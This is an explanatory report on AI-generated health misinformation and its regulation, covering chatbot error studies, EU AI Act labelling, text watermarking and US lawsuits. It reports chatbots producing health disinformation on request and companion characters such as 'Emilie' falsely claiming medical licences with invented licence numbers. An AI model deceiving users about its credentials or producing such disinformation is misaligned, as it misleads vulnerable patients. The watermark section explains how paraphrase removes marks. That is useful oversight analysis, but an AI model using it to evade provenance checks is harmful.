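Chatbots can also repeat false claims from fake studies. In 2024 researchers invented a disease called "bixonimania", supposedly a redness of the eyes from too much screen time, and put fake studies about it online. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that the papers came from a nonexistent university and contained the line "this entire paper is made up". Chatbots soon described the disease as real. This suggests that a model may pass on a document's content without its disclaimer, even when the disclaimer would be obvious to a human reader.

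Ramaswamy and colleagues (2026, *Nature Medicine*) tested ChatGPT Health, a product built to answer patients' health questions. They gave it 60 cases written by clinicians, with variations that produced 960 answers. In 52% of the emergencies, it recommended less urgent care than the patient needed. It recognised textbook emergencies such as strokes, but in some cases of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, it recommended seeing a doctor within a day or two. The cases were difficult by design, so the 52% figure does not show how often it misses real emergencies.

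All of these studies predate GPT-6, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4, so their error rates are not estimates for chatbots in late 2026. The studies are more useful as a guide to the kinds of mistake to test for.

### AI answers at the top of a search page

People who never use a chatbot may still read AI health advice, because Google puts AI-written summaries called AI Overviews above many search results. In January 2026 the Guardian reported that one summary had included advice for people with pancreatic cancer to avoid high-fat food. Specialists said this was the opposite of the right advice, because these patients often struggle to keep up their weight and may become too weak for treatment. Another summary gave normal ranges for liver blood tests without allowing for differences such as age and sex, so someone with serious liver disease could have concluded that they were healthy.

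Google removed the summaries for some of the liver searches, but the Guardian then found that slightly rewording the searches could still bring them up. Facebook's fact-checkers had a similar problem with reworded claims.

The Guardian's examples show that serious errors reached the public, but not how common such errors are, because the newspaper selected bad answers. AI Overviews are easier to inspect than a private chat, since anyone can type in the same search. They also appear next to ordinary links, so a reader who distrusts the summary can open a hospital's page with one click, though the summary's position at the top gives them little reason to.

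### Stem cell clinics in the sources

Chatbots increasingly show links to support their answers, which should make errors easier to catch. Simon Fraser University's *New study warns of dangers behind AI chatbots and 'concerning' health advice* (2026) describes a November 2026 study of where those links lead. Researchers led by Jeremy Snyder asked six chatbots about stem cells as a treatment for autism, Alzheimer's disease and cerebral palsy. A typical question was "Can stem cells cure Alzheimer's disease?" They ran 540 queries from five cities in Europe and North America and collected 5,025 links.

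Of these links, 23.4% led to businesses that sell treatments to consumers. Only 3.7% led to governments and other public institutions. Research institutions accounted for 49.1%, news media for 11.9% and community organisations for 9.7%. These shares differed greatly between chatbots, as the table shows.

| Chatbot | Share of links to for-profit treatment providers |
|---|---|
| Llama | 53% |
| Gemini | 28% |
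| ChatGPT | 24% |
| DeepSeek | 8% |
| Claude | 4% |
| Grok | 0.8% |

Some of the businesses were probably not trying to sell stem cells. Of the for-profit links, 17.3% led to clinics that offer applied behaviour analysis, a therapy for people with autism that the researchers had not mentioned in their questions. The researchers suspect that these clinics published pages about stem cells just to appear in related searches. If so, pages written to attract search traffic now also get clinics cited by chatbots.

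The figures describe the chatbots' sources, not the accuracy of their answers. A chatbot could link to a clinic and still correctly say that the treatment is unproven. But many of the clinics made unsupported claims, and Snyder worries that a small link makes an answer look like established fact. Simon Fraser University's account does not give the chatbots' versions, so it is hard to tell whether Grok's low figure reflects a better model, a different search tool or something else.

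A source label would do more good here than on most AI answers. Software could often establish that a clinic sells the treatment without having to settle any medical question, and a desperate parent should know that. The gap between Llama and Grok also suggests that developers can largely avoid such sources. Doing so would help the many users who never look at a link.

### The US government's own chatbot

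On 29 September 2026 the White House launched America.gov, a website with a chatbot advertised as giving "simple answers only from official government sources". Answering only from those sources would be about as strict as reliance on trusted sources can get. Legum (2026) reports in *Watch Trump's new chatbot debunk his lies* that the developers had help from Google's Gemini and from Grok.

Kennedy, the health secretary, told a conference that patients could get a second opinion from AI that was "much better informed than any doctor". Céline Gounder, a doctor and CBS News's medical correspondent, tested this claim by asking America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, 37 questions about autism, vaccines and other health topics. In *I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions* (2026), she reports both right and wrong answers, and points out that the chatbot cites agencies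 that Kennedy runs, including the CDC.

One journalist's test of 37 questions is small, but it is enough to refute the idea that official sources guarantee correct answers. A chatbot that relies on official sources can go wrong in at least two ways, by misreading a sound page or by accurately reporting an unsound one, such as the CDC's revised page on vaccines and autism. Better models will misread pages less often, but they will not correct errors in official sources if their instructions confine them to those sources.

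America.gov also showed how quickly an audit can go out of date. At first the chatbot contradicted President Trump on subjects such as the 2020 election, which he wrongly claims to have won. It soon stopped answering certain political questions, although it still debunked some of his other claims, according to The Straits Times' *US government’s new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026). Nothing suggests that anyone changed the health answers in the same way. But a chatbot's operator can change its answers within hours without users seeing any trace, whereas reporters could compare the old and new versions of the CDC's page line by line. An auditor would need to repeat the same questions regularly and publish the date of each test.

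### How the medical disclaimer disappeared

Early chatbots often told users that they were not doctors. *A longitudinal analysis of declining medical safety messaging in generative AI models* (Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou, 2025) measured how much this practice has declined. The researchers gave 500 medical questions and 1,500 medical images (mammograms, chest X-rays and photographs of skin conditions) to models released between 2022 and 2025. They then searched the answers for warnings not to treat them as professional medical advice.

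The share of answers to medical questions that contained a disclaimer fell from 26.3% in 2022 to 0.97% in 2025. For answers about images, the share fell from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025, and most of the 2025 models gave no disclaimers. Models that interpreted the images more accurately tended to include fewer disclaimers.

KFF described a similar change in tone in an earlier review. In 2023, ChatGPT named agencies such as the CDC only in answers about COVID-19 or vaccines, and for most other health claims it just suggested consulting trusted sources. Chatbots later began to cite specific institutions and studies more readily. This was an improvement in some ways, since the earlier advice was useless to people who didn't know which sources to trust. But Gemini sometimes got details of the studies wrong, and Copilot's links sometimes led to third-party summaries.

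Sharma and colleagues want developers to bring disclaimers back and adapt them to the clinical context. Adapting them matters more than increasing their number, because the same sentence on every answer would probably achieve as little as the supplement notice does. Even in 2022, three quarters of the answers had no disclaimer. Users could easily have taken a missing disclaimer as a sign that an answer was safe, and no study has shown that the disclaimers were on the answers that most needed them.

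The decline does show that voluntary disclaimers cannot be relied on to last. No law required developers to keep them, and they disappeared within three years, while hundreds of millions of people were getting used to asking chatbots about their health. Some products may have replaced them with a fixed line at the bottom of the screen, such as "AI can make mistakes". Sharma and colleagues did not count those lines because they searched only the chatbots' answers.

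### Health disinformation on request

Most of the tests above looked for accidental errors. Researchers have also tested whether people can deliberately get chatbots to produce false health claims. Modi and colleagues (2025) report in the *Annals of Internal Medicine* that when they tried this with five leading models, 88% of the answers were disinformation. Four of the models, from OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI, gave false answers every time, while Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so 40% of the time. All five date from 2024, and developers have since strengthened their safeguards.

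The difference between the models is the most useful part of this result because it shows that safeguards could already prevent much disinformation without making a model useless. A regulator could therefore reasonably ask why one company's product refused and another's did not. The difference is also a reason to report results for each model, since an average hides the best and the worst.

Nan reviews research suggesting that medical specialisation does not protect models, since those adapted for medicine have also proved vulnerable to manipulation by users and to false material in their training data. The danger is greater if the model supports a false claim with a fluent, clinical-sounding explanation, because a plausible causal explanation makes a claim easier to believe and remember.

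Labels can do little about people who set out to deceive. Someone who uses a chatbot to write a false story about a vaccine will copy the text without any warning that came with it. A warning can still reach a sincere user, because the chatbot's developer controls what appears next to the answer.

### Better than a search engine, and sometimes than a doctor

A chatbot should be compared with whatever the person would otherwise have used. For many people that is a search engine, and chatbots compare well with search engines when the question is clear. Fernández-Pichel and colleagues (2025) tested several search engines and language models on health questions with known answers. The search engines' results gave the right answer to between 50% and 70% of the questions. The language models, which included the now outdated GPT-4, answered about 80% correctly.

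In Vaccines Today's *Vaccine information*, Fernández-Pichel praises GPT-4's clear answer that no credible evidence links vaccines to autism, but says other answers were based on a misunderstanding of the question or departed from medical guidelines. His result doesn't contradict the Oxford study, because his team wrote out full questions for the models, while Bean's participants had to work out what to ask.

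Chatbots have done particularly well on vaccines. Laily (2026) examined ChatGPT, Claude, DeepSeek and Docus, a chatbot made for health questions, and found that all four stayed neutral or in favour of vaccination, in line with the scientific consensus. Their answers were harder to read than they should have been. Claude's averaged a reading level of 13.2 on the American scale, which means a reader would need some university education. Tiller's audit also included vaccines but was far more critical overall, so the results evidently depend heavily on the choice of questions.

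In May 2025 OpenAI published HealthBench, a test of 5,000 health conversations with marking criteria written by 262 doctors. GPT-4o scored 32% and o3, a newer model, scored 60%. OpenAI also asked doctors to improve on its models' answers, and they could do so for the models of September 2024 but not for those of April 2025. Such fast progress should not be ignored, even though OpenAI was marking its own products and most of the conversations were artificial. Bean and colleagues found that tests of this kind are a poor guide to how chatbots perform with real users.

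Bean and colleagues cite a study in which a language model alone diagnosed cases better than doctors did, whether or not the doctors had access to it. Doctors with access did only slightly better than those without. Advice to "ask a doctor" is therefore less obviously right than it was in 2022, at least for questions that need knowledge but no physical examination. A warning that frightened people away from a good answer would do some harm, especially to those who can't afford a doctor.

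### Whether fewer errors weaken the case for labels

If one health answer in five were dangerously wrong, a warning under every answer would be worth having, even though it would be unnecessary four times out of five. If the rate fell to one in a thousand, the warning would be unnecessary 999 times out of 1,000, and users would learn to ignore it. Falling error rates therefore weaken the case for a general disclaimer. They also weaken the case for treating "AI-generated" as a sign of doubtful quality, because readers who discount labelled content would be discounting more correct advice as accuracy improved.

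Some harm remains even if dangerous answers are rare. If each of the 230 million people who ask ChatGPT about health asked one question a week, and one answer in a thousand were dangerous, ChatGPT would give 230,000 dangerous answers a week. This is only an illustration, because no one has measured the true rate.

The remaining errors would also be harder to notice, because a user who has received 999 good answers has little reason to doubt the next one. Bad answers also look no different from good ones. Consumer Reports cites a 2025 study in which people often could not tell an AI answer from a doctor's, and often rated AI answers higher even when they were less accurate. Ateev Mehrotra, a doctor at Brown University, told the magazine that some AI information is inaccurate and "it's hard for the user to know where".

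Such a mistake can go unnoticed for months. In 2025 doctors in Seattle described a 60-year-old man who wanted to cut chloride from his diet and, after consulting ChatGPT, replaced his table salt with sodium bromide. Three months later he arrived at a hospital with paranoia and hallucinations caused by bromide poisoning. The doctors never saw his conversation, but when they asked an older version of ChatGPT what could replace chloride, it suggested bromide without giving a specific health warning or asking why they wanted to know. The answer may well have referred to cleaning products, for which bromide can be a sensible substitute, so it was wrong mainly because the man meant to eat it.

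The general disclaimer "AI can make mistakes" would almost certainly not have protected him, and neither would a provenance label, since he knew he was talking to a chatbot. A specific warning not to eat sodium bromide might have protected him. To show that warning at the right moment, a developer would have to know which substances, doses and symptoms its model handles badly, and keep testing as the model changes. As models improve, the effort now put into general disclaimers would be better used to find those cases through tests in which real people ask the questions.

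## The European Union's labelling duties for AI-generated content

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, requires companies to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system and to mark or label certain AI-generated content. Article 50 is about how content was made, whereas California tried to define false medical advice and Singapore's ministers can order corrections to it. It would require a useful label on a video of a fake doctor selling supplements, but would do very little about a chatbot that recommends the wrong dose, because the person who asked usually knows the answer came from AI.

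### What providers and deployers have to do

Article 50 applies to providers, the companies that supply an AI system, and to deployers, the people or organisations that use one professionally. OpenAI is the provider of ChatGPT, and a newspaper that writes articles with it is a deployer.

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design chatbots so that users learn they are dealing with AI. Providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video must also mark the output in a way that software can read, and provide a way to detect the mark. Deployers must visibly disclose deepfakes, as well as AI-written text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest.

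The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain these duties with dozens of examples. The guidelines are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but regulators will probably use them as a starting point. A voluntary code of practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in June 2026, adds technical detail. The table applies both documents to some medical examples.

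| Content | Notice that the user is dealing with AI | Machine-readable mark | Visible AI label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video of an AI-generated doctor selling supplements | Does not apply | Yes | Yes |
| AI-written article on a cancer diet, not reviewed | Does not apply | Yes | Yes |
| The same article after proper human review | Does not apply | Yes | No |
| AI-written advertising text with a health claim | Does not apply | Yes, unless very short | Yes, unless reviewed |
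| Chatbot's short answer about a drug dose | Yes, probably with reminders | No | No |

The AI Act's labelling duties apply whether or not the medical content is correct. The Act's definition of a deepfake includes the word "truthful", but this only helps to decide whether a video needs a label. The label discloses that AI was involved but doesn't identify any false medical claims in the video. The Act also sets accuracy requirements for high-risk systems, which include many medical devices, but these probably wouldn't cover a general-purpose chatbot that its developer doesn't offer for medical use.

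### A professor's fake advice on menopause

In August 2025 a colleague emailed David Taylor-Robinson, a children's public health doctor at the University of Liverpool, to ask if he knew he was on TikTok. He did not. Somebody had used AI to alter footage of him speaking at a conference so that he seemed to describe "thermometer leg", a supposed menopause symptom in which women who get too hot at night stick a leg out of bed. *Revealed* (2025), an investigation by the British fact-checking organisation Full Fact, reports that the fake professor then recommended a probiotic from Wellness Nest, an American supplements company, and directed viewers to a link in the account's profile.

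TikTok first told the university that it had found no violation. It later told Taylor-Robinson and his children that the videos did break its rules, but only limited their reach. The account stayed up until Full Fact contacted TikTok on 24 September, when the video had more than 365,000 views. TikTok blamed a moderation error. A friend's wife had almost believed the video before her daughter told her it was fake.

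The video would need a visible label if somebody made it for an EU audience today. The Act defines a deepfake as AI-generated or manipulated image, audio or video content that resembles existing people, objects, places, entities or events and would falsely appear authentic or truthful. The maker's intent does not affect whether content meets this definition. The European Commission interprets "existing" to cover anyone who could plausibly exist, so an invented doctor counts too. This matters because many of the AI doctors on social media are not copies of a real person.

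A lighter rule applies to deepfakes in evidently artistic, satirical or fictional works, but a supplement seller could not rely on it. The Commission's examples of videos that don't qualify include one in the style of a teleshopping channel, with simulated people demonstrating a product, and one in which a realistic synthetic influencer tests a sponsored product.

The label must be visible at first exposure, without the viewer clicking on anything. According to the law firm Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026), the code offers free icons, including one for fully AI-generated content and one for AI-modified content. In user tests, people noticed and understood icons better with a word such as "modified" in them.

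An AI label on the Taylor-Robinson video would have cast doubt on his supposed endorsement, but it would not have shown whether the product worked, and Full Fact did not check that. A label would have had the same limitation for the fake Czech cardiologist's cure. A real doctor could make the same claims on camera, and the video would not need an AI label.

### Who would have to label the video

Whoever used the AI tool in a professional capacity must label the video. Wellness Nest pays people to share links to its website, and some accounts that posted deepfakes seemed to use such links. The company told Full Fact that the accounts were "100% unaffiliated" with it. It did not answer when Full Fact asked whether any of the links belonged to its affiliate programme or had led to sales.

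Wellness Nest might not have to label the content even if the accounts belonged to paid affiliates. Under the guidelines, a company that commissions an advertisement is not a deployer if it has no say in how the agency uses AI. The FTC is stricter because it treats paid influencers' claims as the seller's advertising. EU consumer law could still apply to the company, and the guidelines make clear that a label does not make a misleading advertisement lawful. California legislators have taken a more direct approach with a bill on AI-generated health advertising.

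It is less clear how the labelling duties apply to an account that isn't selling anything yet. Science Feedback's *Beware of AI-generated doctors giving health advice on social media* (2026) describes 18 TikTok accounts with AI-generated doctors that fact-checkers found within a few hours. One doctor claimed that raw cacao and beetroot can "unclog your arteries". Several accounts did not openly sell products, but most had hundreds of thousands of followers, and Science Feedback suspects their owners planned to make money later. Two videos from one account had drawn more than 14 million views.

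The European Commission's guidelines exempt individuals who post deepfakes on social media in a purely personal capacity, but not those who regularly earn money from them. The guidelines do not settle whether the exemption covers someone who is building an audience to sell next year. Regulators could reasonably treat such an account as a business, since someone who posts deepfakes of a surgeon every day probably has a commercial purpose.

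Anonymity is a bigger problem. TikTok already required creators to label realistic AI content, but the 18 accounts generally ignored it. People willing to impersonate a surgeon probably won't obey the EU's rule either, unless somebody can identify them.

### An AI-written article about diet and cancer

A lifestyle website that publishes an AI-written article on what to eat during cancer treatment normally has to label it, because public health is a matter of public interest. The European Commission gives the very similar example of an article comparing how various diets affect a disease in middle-aged women. An article behind a paywall still counts as published, since many unrelated people can read it.

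The website can leave off the label if it meets two conditions. A person must review the article or exercise editorial control over it, and a person or company must take editorial responsibility for publishing it. The reviewer must examine the article's substance and, under the guidelines, at least check its facts. Correcting the grammar or having a second AI system review the first one's work is not enough. If AI makes a substantive change after the editor has approved the article, the website loses the exemption.

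Article 50 comes closest to a rule about accuracy in making fact-checking a condition of the exemption from labelling. But this is only an incentive, since a publisher can label the article "AI-generated" and skip the check.

Suppose the article tells people with pancreatic cancer to avoid high-fat food, as one of Google's AI summaries did. Without review, the article would need a label, which might make readers hesitate. If an editor checked it against a general healthy-eating page and approved it, it would no longer need a label, although the advice would still be dangerous. Under the guidelines, a human reviewer should have relevant knowledge of the subject, which should rule out that editor. But the guidelines also allow control by a responsible editor, who has to verify the facts and sources but does not need medical training.

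A regulator would find it hard to tell a careful review from a quick one. The code requires a publisher to name whoever holds editorial responsibility and document how it organises reviews, but Freshfields points out that the publisher need not record each review. A short record of who checked a medical article, and against which sources, would take little effort and give an inspector something to examine.

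These labels, like other AI labels, may lead readers to trust unlabelled content too much. Readers may assume that an unlabelled article has been fact-checked, when a person may have written it without checking anything or the publisher may have broken the law by omitting the label.

### Health claims in advertising text

AI-written advertising text usually needs no visible label, because the European Commission does not regard it as informing the public on a matter of public interest. But it limits this exclusion to text "not including any claims related to e.g. health, consumer safety or sustainability". A shop can therefore use AI to describe a shampoo's scent without disclosing it. If the shop uses AI to write that a supplement helps people recover from chemotherapy, it apparently has to disclose the use of AI or have somebody review the text.

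This distinction is sensible, but it does not require the seller to have any evidence. A company that labels its chemotherapy claim has complied with Article 50 even if no study supports the claim. Anyone challenging the claim would have to use other laws, such as the EU's rules on misleading advertising or its regulation on health claims for food. An American seller would need scientific evidence for the same claim, whether or not AI wrote it.

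Pictures fall under the rules on deepfakes instead. An AI-generated image counts as a deepfake if it makes a product look better than it is and could mislead buyers. A picture of a real bottle of tablets in front of an AI-generated beach normally does not count as one.

### A chatbot's answer about a dose

Article 50 hardly affects a chatbot's advice to take two paracetamol tablets every four hours, but the chatbot's provider must tell users that they are dealing with AI, in words they can't easily miss. A line in the terms of use is not enough, and neither is calling the chatbot an "assistant". Providers can skip the notice if the interaction is obviously with AI. The European Commission allows this exception for tools restricted to trained health professionals, but not for chatbots that the general public can use.

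One prominent notice before the conversation is usually enough. For health advice, the Commission thinks periodic reminders will probably be needed, because the risk of misleading people is higher. It also warns of "banner blindness", in which people stop noticing a message they see too often, as seems to have happened with Facebook's COVID-19 information panels.

The Commission wants to prevent people from relying too heavily on AI and to help them judge how far to trust it. Labelling is reasonable for somebody who thinks they are messaging a nurse, but it does less for users who opened ChatGPT on purpose, like the man who poisoned himself with bromide. A parent reminded that the chatbot is an AI would still not know that it had failed to ask about insulin already in the child's body.

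The visible label for text does not apply to the chatbot's answer, because nobody has published it. The guidelines give the example of a news summary that only the person who asked for it can see. Singapore's law on online falsehoods, by contrast, can cover a statement available to a single user. If a pharmacy copied the chatbot's answer onto its website, it would be publishing the answer and would need either a label or a proper review.

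Google's AI summaries are harder to classify. Each appears in response to a search, like a chatbot's answer, but thousands of people may type the same words and see much the same text. The guidelines do not discuss this case. Treating popular health summaries as published text would make sense, because they can spread a mistake as widely as an article.

The machine-readable mark does not help with the faulty advice on the paracetamol dose either, because the code does not require providers to watermark text shorter than 200 tokens, the words or parts of words that a language model processes. That is about 150 English words, and the advice has fewer than 20.

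### How signed metadata works

The code relies mainly on signed metadata and watermarks. The best-known version of signed metadata is the C2PA standard, which works in four steps.

1. When an AI tool creates an image, it also writes a record stating, for example, that AI generated the image, which tool did so and when.
2. It computes a hash of the image, a short string of characters that would almost certainly change if anyone altered the file, and adds it to the record.
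3. It signs the record with a secret cryptographic key. A certificate connects the signature to the company that made the tool.
4. A viewer's software checks the signature with a matching public key and computes the hash again. If someone has changed the image or the record, the check fails.

A valid record is extremely difficult to forge without the key, but it is easily lost because it is attached to the image file and is not part of the picture. A screenshot creates a new file without the record, and many websites discard such data when they compress an upload. The resulting file looks like one that never had a record, so a missing record is not evidence that a picture is real.

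When a user pastes a chatbot's answer into an email, only the words are copied, with no file to hold the record. The code therefore lets providers use a single technique for ordinary text, whereas images, audio and video generally need at least two.

### How a text watermark works

A watermark is hidden in the content itself. In text, it is a statistical pattern in the choice of words. John Kirchenbauer and colleagues at the University of Maryland described a well-known method in 2023.

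A language model writes one token at a time and gives every possible next token a probability. At each step, watermarking software uses a secret key and the previous token to divide the vocabulary anew into a "green" half and a "red" half, then makes the green tokens slightly more likely. Readers don't notice, because the model often has several good words to choose from.

A detector with the same key can reconstruct each division and count the green tokens. In text without the watermark, about half should be green by chance. If a text has T tokens and G of them are green, the detector calculates how far the count is from chance:

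z = (G − T/2) / √(T/4)

Suppose 70% of the tokens are green. A text of 200 tokens then has 140 green tokens instead of the expected 100, and z is about 5.7. Chance would produce such a result less than once in 100 million texts. A text of 20 tokens has 14 green tokens instead of the expected 10, and z is about 1.8. Chance would produce at least 14 green tokens in about 6% of such texts, which is far too often to justify accusing a writer of using AI. This is why the code exempts short text.

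Medical facts are particularly hard to watermark, even in longer answers. A model can embed a watermark by choosing "useful" over "helpful", but changing a number in "eight tablets in 24 hours" would change the dose. The watermark therefore tends to be weakest in the parts of an answer where accuracy matters most.

Copying and pasting a long passage preserves the watermark because the words stay the same, but paraphrasing removes it. New words are no more likely to be green than red, and they also change how the detector divides the vocabulary for the words that follow, so the share of green words falls back towards half. Translation has the same effect. People can also remove a watermark unintentionally, for example by explaining a chatbot's advice to a relative in their own words.

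According to the law firm PLMJ, the code treats watermark detection in ordinary text as one of the less reliable methods and allows only specialists to use it. That is a sensible precaution against false accusations, but it means a watermark in a chatbot's medical advice is mainly useful to researchers and regulators, because ordinary readers cannot check for it.

Watermarks in images and video are more practical because there is far more data to hide a pattern in, and a good one can survive a screenshot. Google uses its own system, SynthID, alongside C2PA. *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency* (Massin, 2026) mentions partnerships on AI transparency with OpenAI, NVIDIA and others. These partnerships should help, because a doctor's office checking a suspicious video would not know which company's detector to use. Under the code, providers have until 2 February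 2027 to make their watermark detectors work together.

*The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained* (Garina, 2026) says that no single technique can yet meet the Act's requirements that marks be effective, reliable, robust and interoperable. Garina adds that there are no common benchmarks for testing marking techniques, so at first providers will mostly assess their own.

### Platforms often drop the marks

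A well-made mark helps viewers only if the platform keeps and displays it. In October 2025 The Washington Post uploaded a fake video made with OpenAI's Sora to eight social platforms. Only YouTube told viewers the video was fake, and it did so in the description. The same month, the investigative outlet Indicator reported that platforms had correctly labelled only about 30% of the 516 AI-generated posts in its audit.

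Both tests took place before Article 50 applied, but the Act does not require platforms to preserve marks, because a platform that only distributes other people's content is neither a provider nor a deployer. The European Commission "strongly encouraged" platforms to preserve marks and labels. The EU's Digital Services Act goes a little further. It requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce systemic risks, and lists prominent marking of deepfakes as one way to do so.

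Platforms can do more when they choose to, as Google did when it added "altered or synthetic content" labels to a YouTube account's videos after Full Fact pointed them out. TikTok told Science Feedback that, of the violating content it removed in one quarter of 2025, it had found 99.3% before anybody reported it. That figure excludes violating content that TikTok failed to remove, which had included the fake doctors. Meta has had a policy of labelling AI content since 2024 and has signed the code, according to Reinisch (2026), in *Meta is Signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency*.

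The biggest weakness in the EU's rules on fake doctors is probably that they place no duty on platforms. The person who makes a video may be anonymous and outside Europe, but TikTok, Meta and Google are easy to find.

### Deadlines, fines and enforcement so far

Most of Article 50 took effect on 2 August 2026. Generative systems that were already on the market had until 2 December to start marking their output. The duties to tell users they are dealing with AI and to label deepfakes and published text had no such extension. Deepfakes made before August do not need labels, so the original Taylor-Robinson video would be exempt even if it were still online.

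Regulators can fine companies up to €15 million or 3% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized firms, the limit is whichever is lower. This protects start-ups, but also small sellers of miracle cures. A business that earns €200,000 a year from supplement videos would face a maximum fine of €6,000 for leaving off the labels, which it might treat as a cost of doing business.

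National market surveillance authorities enforce most of the rules. The Commission's AI Office supervises chatbots, such as ChatGPT, and other systems that a company builds on its own model. Anyone can complain, so a doctor in Taylor-Robinson's position would not have to rely on TikTok's moderators. But a patient with a wrong dose could complain about a missing notice but not about the dose.

No fine under Article 50 seems to have become public by early December 2026. Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, explained the penalties on the day the transition period ended but mentioned no case. It is too early to conclude much from this, because the extra time for existing systems to add marks had only just ended.

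More encouragingly, the European Commission (2026) had listed 266 signatories to the code by 18 November, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The main AI companies will therefore probably mark most of what their tools produce. But the makers of fake doctor videos have little reason to sign, and they can look for a tool whose provider ignores the rules.

### China's rules for platforms and medical accounts

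Since 1 September 2025, China has required visible labels on many kinds of AI-generated content and hidden labels in file metadata. Unlike the EU, it also requires platforms to check uploads for the hidden label and warn viewers when they find it. If the metadata is missing but a platform detects other signs of AI, the platform must mark the content as suspected to be AI-generated. A supplement seller who removed the label from a fake doctor video could therefore still have the video flagged. For a chatbot, the label can appear in the interface around the conversation, so a Chinese user who asks about paracetamol learns no more from the label than a European user does.

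China also has separate rules on who can give medical advice online. In August 2025, its internet regulator, its health ministry and two other agencies told platforms to verify the qualifications of accounts that offer medical education. These accounts must state their sources and label AI-generated material, and they must not disguise advertisements as education. An invented doctor should fail the qualification check, whether or not anyone notices that AI made the video. But the check has the same weakness as YouTube's licence checks, since a qualified doctor can still be wrong. It also gives the authorities more control over which doctors the public hears. In January 2020, Wuhan police reprimanded Li Wenliang, a qualified ophthalmologist, for spreading false statements after he warned colleagues about the illness later named COVID-19.

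## State laws and lawsuits over chatbot medical advice in the United States

American states have begun to regulate chatbots that give medical advice, mostly by banning them from posing as licensed doctors. The main state laws do not require the advice to be correct. People harmed by a wrong answer have to rely on older laws about negligence and defective products, and several have sued OpenAI. AI companies can raise defences based on free speech and on Section 230, the law that protects websites from liability for what their users post. A policy the FTC proposed in July 2026 could give them another defence.

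### Pennsylvania and the psychiatrist "Emilie"

On 1 May 2026 Pennsylvania sued Character Technologies, whose Character.AI service lets users create AI characters and talk to them. The state's case is based on one conversation, described in the Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026). An investigator in Harrisburg opened a free account, searched for "psychiatry" and picked a character called Emilie, whose description read "Doctor of psychiatry. You are her patient." By mid-April, users had interacted with Emilie about 45,500 times.

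The investigator told the character Emilie that he felt sad, empty, tired and unmotivated. Emilie mentioned depression and asked if he wanted to book an assessment. When he asked whether Emilie could assess if medication might help, the character replied, "Well technically, I could. It's within my remit as a Doctor." It claimed to have a medical degree from Imperial College London, seven years in practice and a licence in Pennsylvania, and gave an invalid licence number.

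Pennsylvania had no law on chatbots, so it sued under its Medical Practice Act, which is decades old, according to *No AI Law, No Problem*, a commentary by the law firm Duane Morris. The Act bans anyone without a licence from practising medicine or claiming to be authorised to practise it, for example by using the title of doctor. The state does not have to show that anybody was hurt, and a court that finds a violation must order it to stop. Pennsylvania has asked for such an order but not for money. According to the law firm Dechert, it is also seeking a preliminary injunction, which would apply while the case continues.

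In its petition, the state objects to a false statement about who was giving the advice. It does not allege that Emilie's advice was wrong, and depression is a reasonable thing to mention to someone with those symptoms. The state's case is much easier to prove than one about medical accuracy, because an official can look up a licence number in a register in a minute and nobody has to decide what the scientific consensus is.

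The same approach would not catch the faulty paracetamol advice if the chatbot that gave it had never claimed to be a doctor. The Medical Practice Act also bans practising medicine without a licence, and Pennsylvania could argue that offering a psychiatric assessment counts as practice whatever the chatbot claims to be. But if a court accepted this argument, it would cast doubt on the legality of much of what ChatGPT does every day, including giving correct and useful answers. The state has sensibly concentrated on the title and the licence number.

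### Is a fictional doctor a false one?

Character Technologies would not comment on the lawsuit but told NPR that its characters are fictional and meant for entertainment. According to Michigan Public's *Pennsylvania sues Character.AI over claims chatbot posed as doctor* (2026), the company said that every chat carries prominent disclaimers stating that a character is not a real person, that everything it says should be treated as fiction, and that users should not rely on it for professional advice.

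This defence has some merit. A novelist might want to rehearse a scene with a psychiatrist, and a fictional psychiatrist who denied having a licence would spoil it. The investigator also knew that he was talking to software. But Emilie contradicted the disclaimer by saying yes when asked whether she was licensed in Pennsylvania, and a depressed user who asks that question is probably trying to find out whether the advice is real. The FTC would not let a seller fix a false advertisement with a disclaimer that contradicts it, though the Medical Practice Act is a different law and the court could rule differently.

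Other companies' chatbots behave the same way. In June 2026 a reporter for Spotlight PA, a local news organisation, asked characters on popular companion and role-playing chatbots for a diagnosis. Characters on five sites (Talkie, Janitor, Kindroid, Replika and Nomi.AI) gave false Pennsylvania licence numbers, according to *As Pennsylvania cracks down on AI, multiple chatbots continue to pose as doctors* (White, 2026). Talkie's "Dr. Jenna", which had more than 1,300 followers, gave the number 12345.

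The Replika character at first said it could not give advice and recommended seeing a healthcare provider. It gave a licence number only after the reporter told the character that it was a doctor. Replika's failure is less serious than Emilie's because a user would have to introduce the false claim before being misled by it. Under the same circumstances, ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini did not claim to be licensed, so developers can evidently prevent the problem.

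Kindroid told White that its model makes up a licence number to suit the role, just as it would make up a patient's history, and cannot check the medical board's register. This accurately describes how language models work. It is also a good reason to add a simple filter that stops the model from giving licence numbers to anyone who might believe them, since the model cannot verify that they are real.

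### The case after the bankruptcy

No ruling in the Pennsylvania case seems to have become public by early December 2026, and Character Technologies may soon have little business left. It filed for bankruptcy on 12 October, blaming "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026). It had faced several other lawsuits, including some from families whose children had died by suicide, which it settled in January on undisclosed terms.

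On 2 December Character.ai announced the result of an auction. Smirks and Pangs Acquisition offered more than $32 million for the platform, including the brand, the apps and the AI models. Disney offered $20 million for a licence to some of the technology and for certain other assets. Both sales need the bankruptcy court's approval, and *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) gives 7 and 8 December as the hearing dates.

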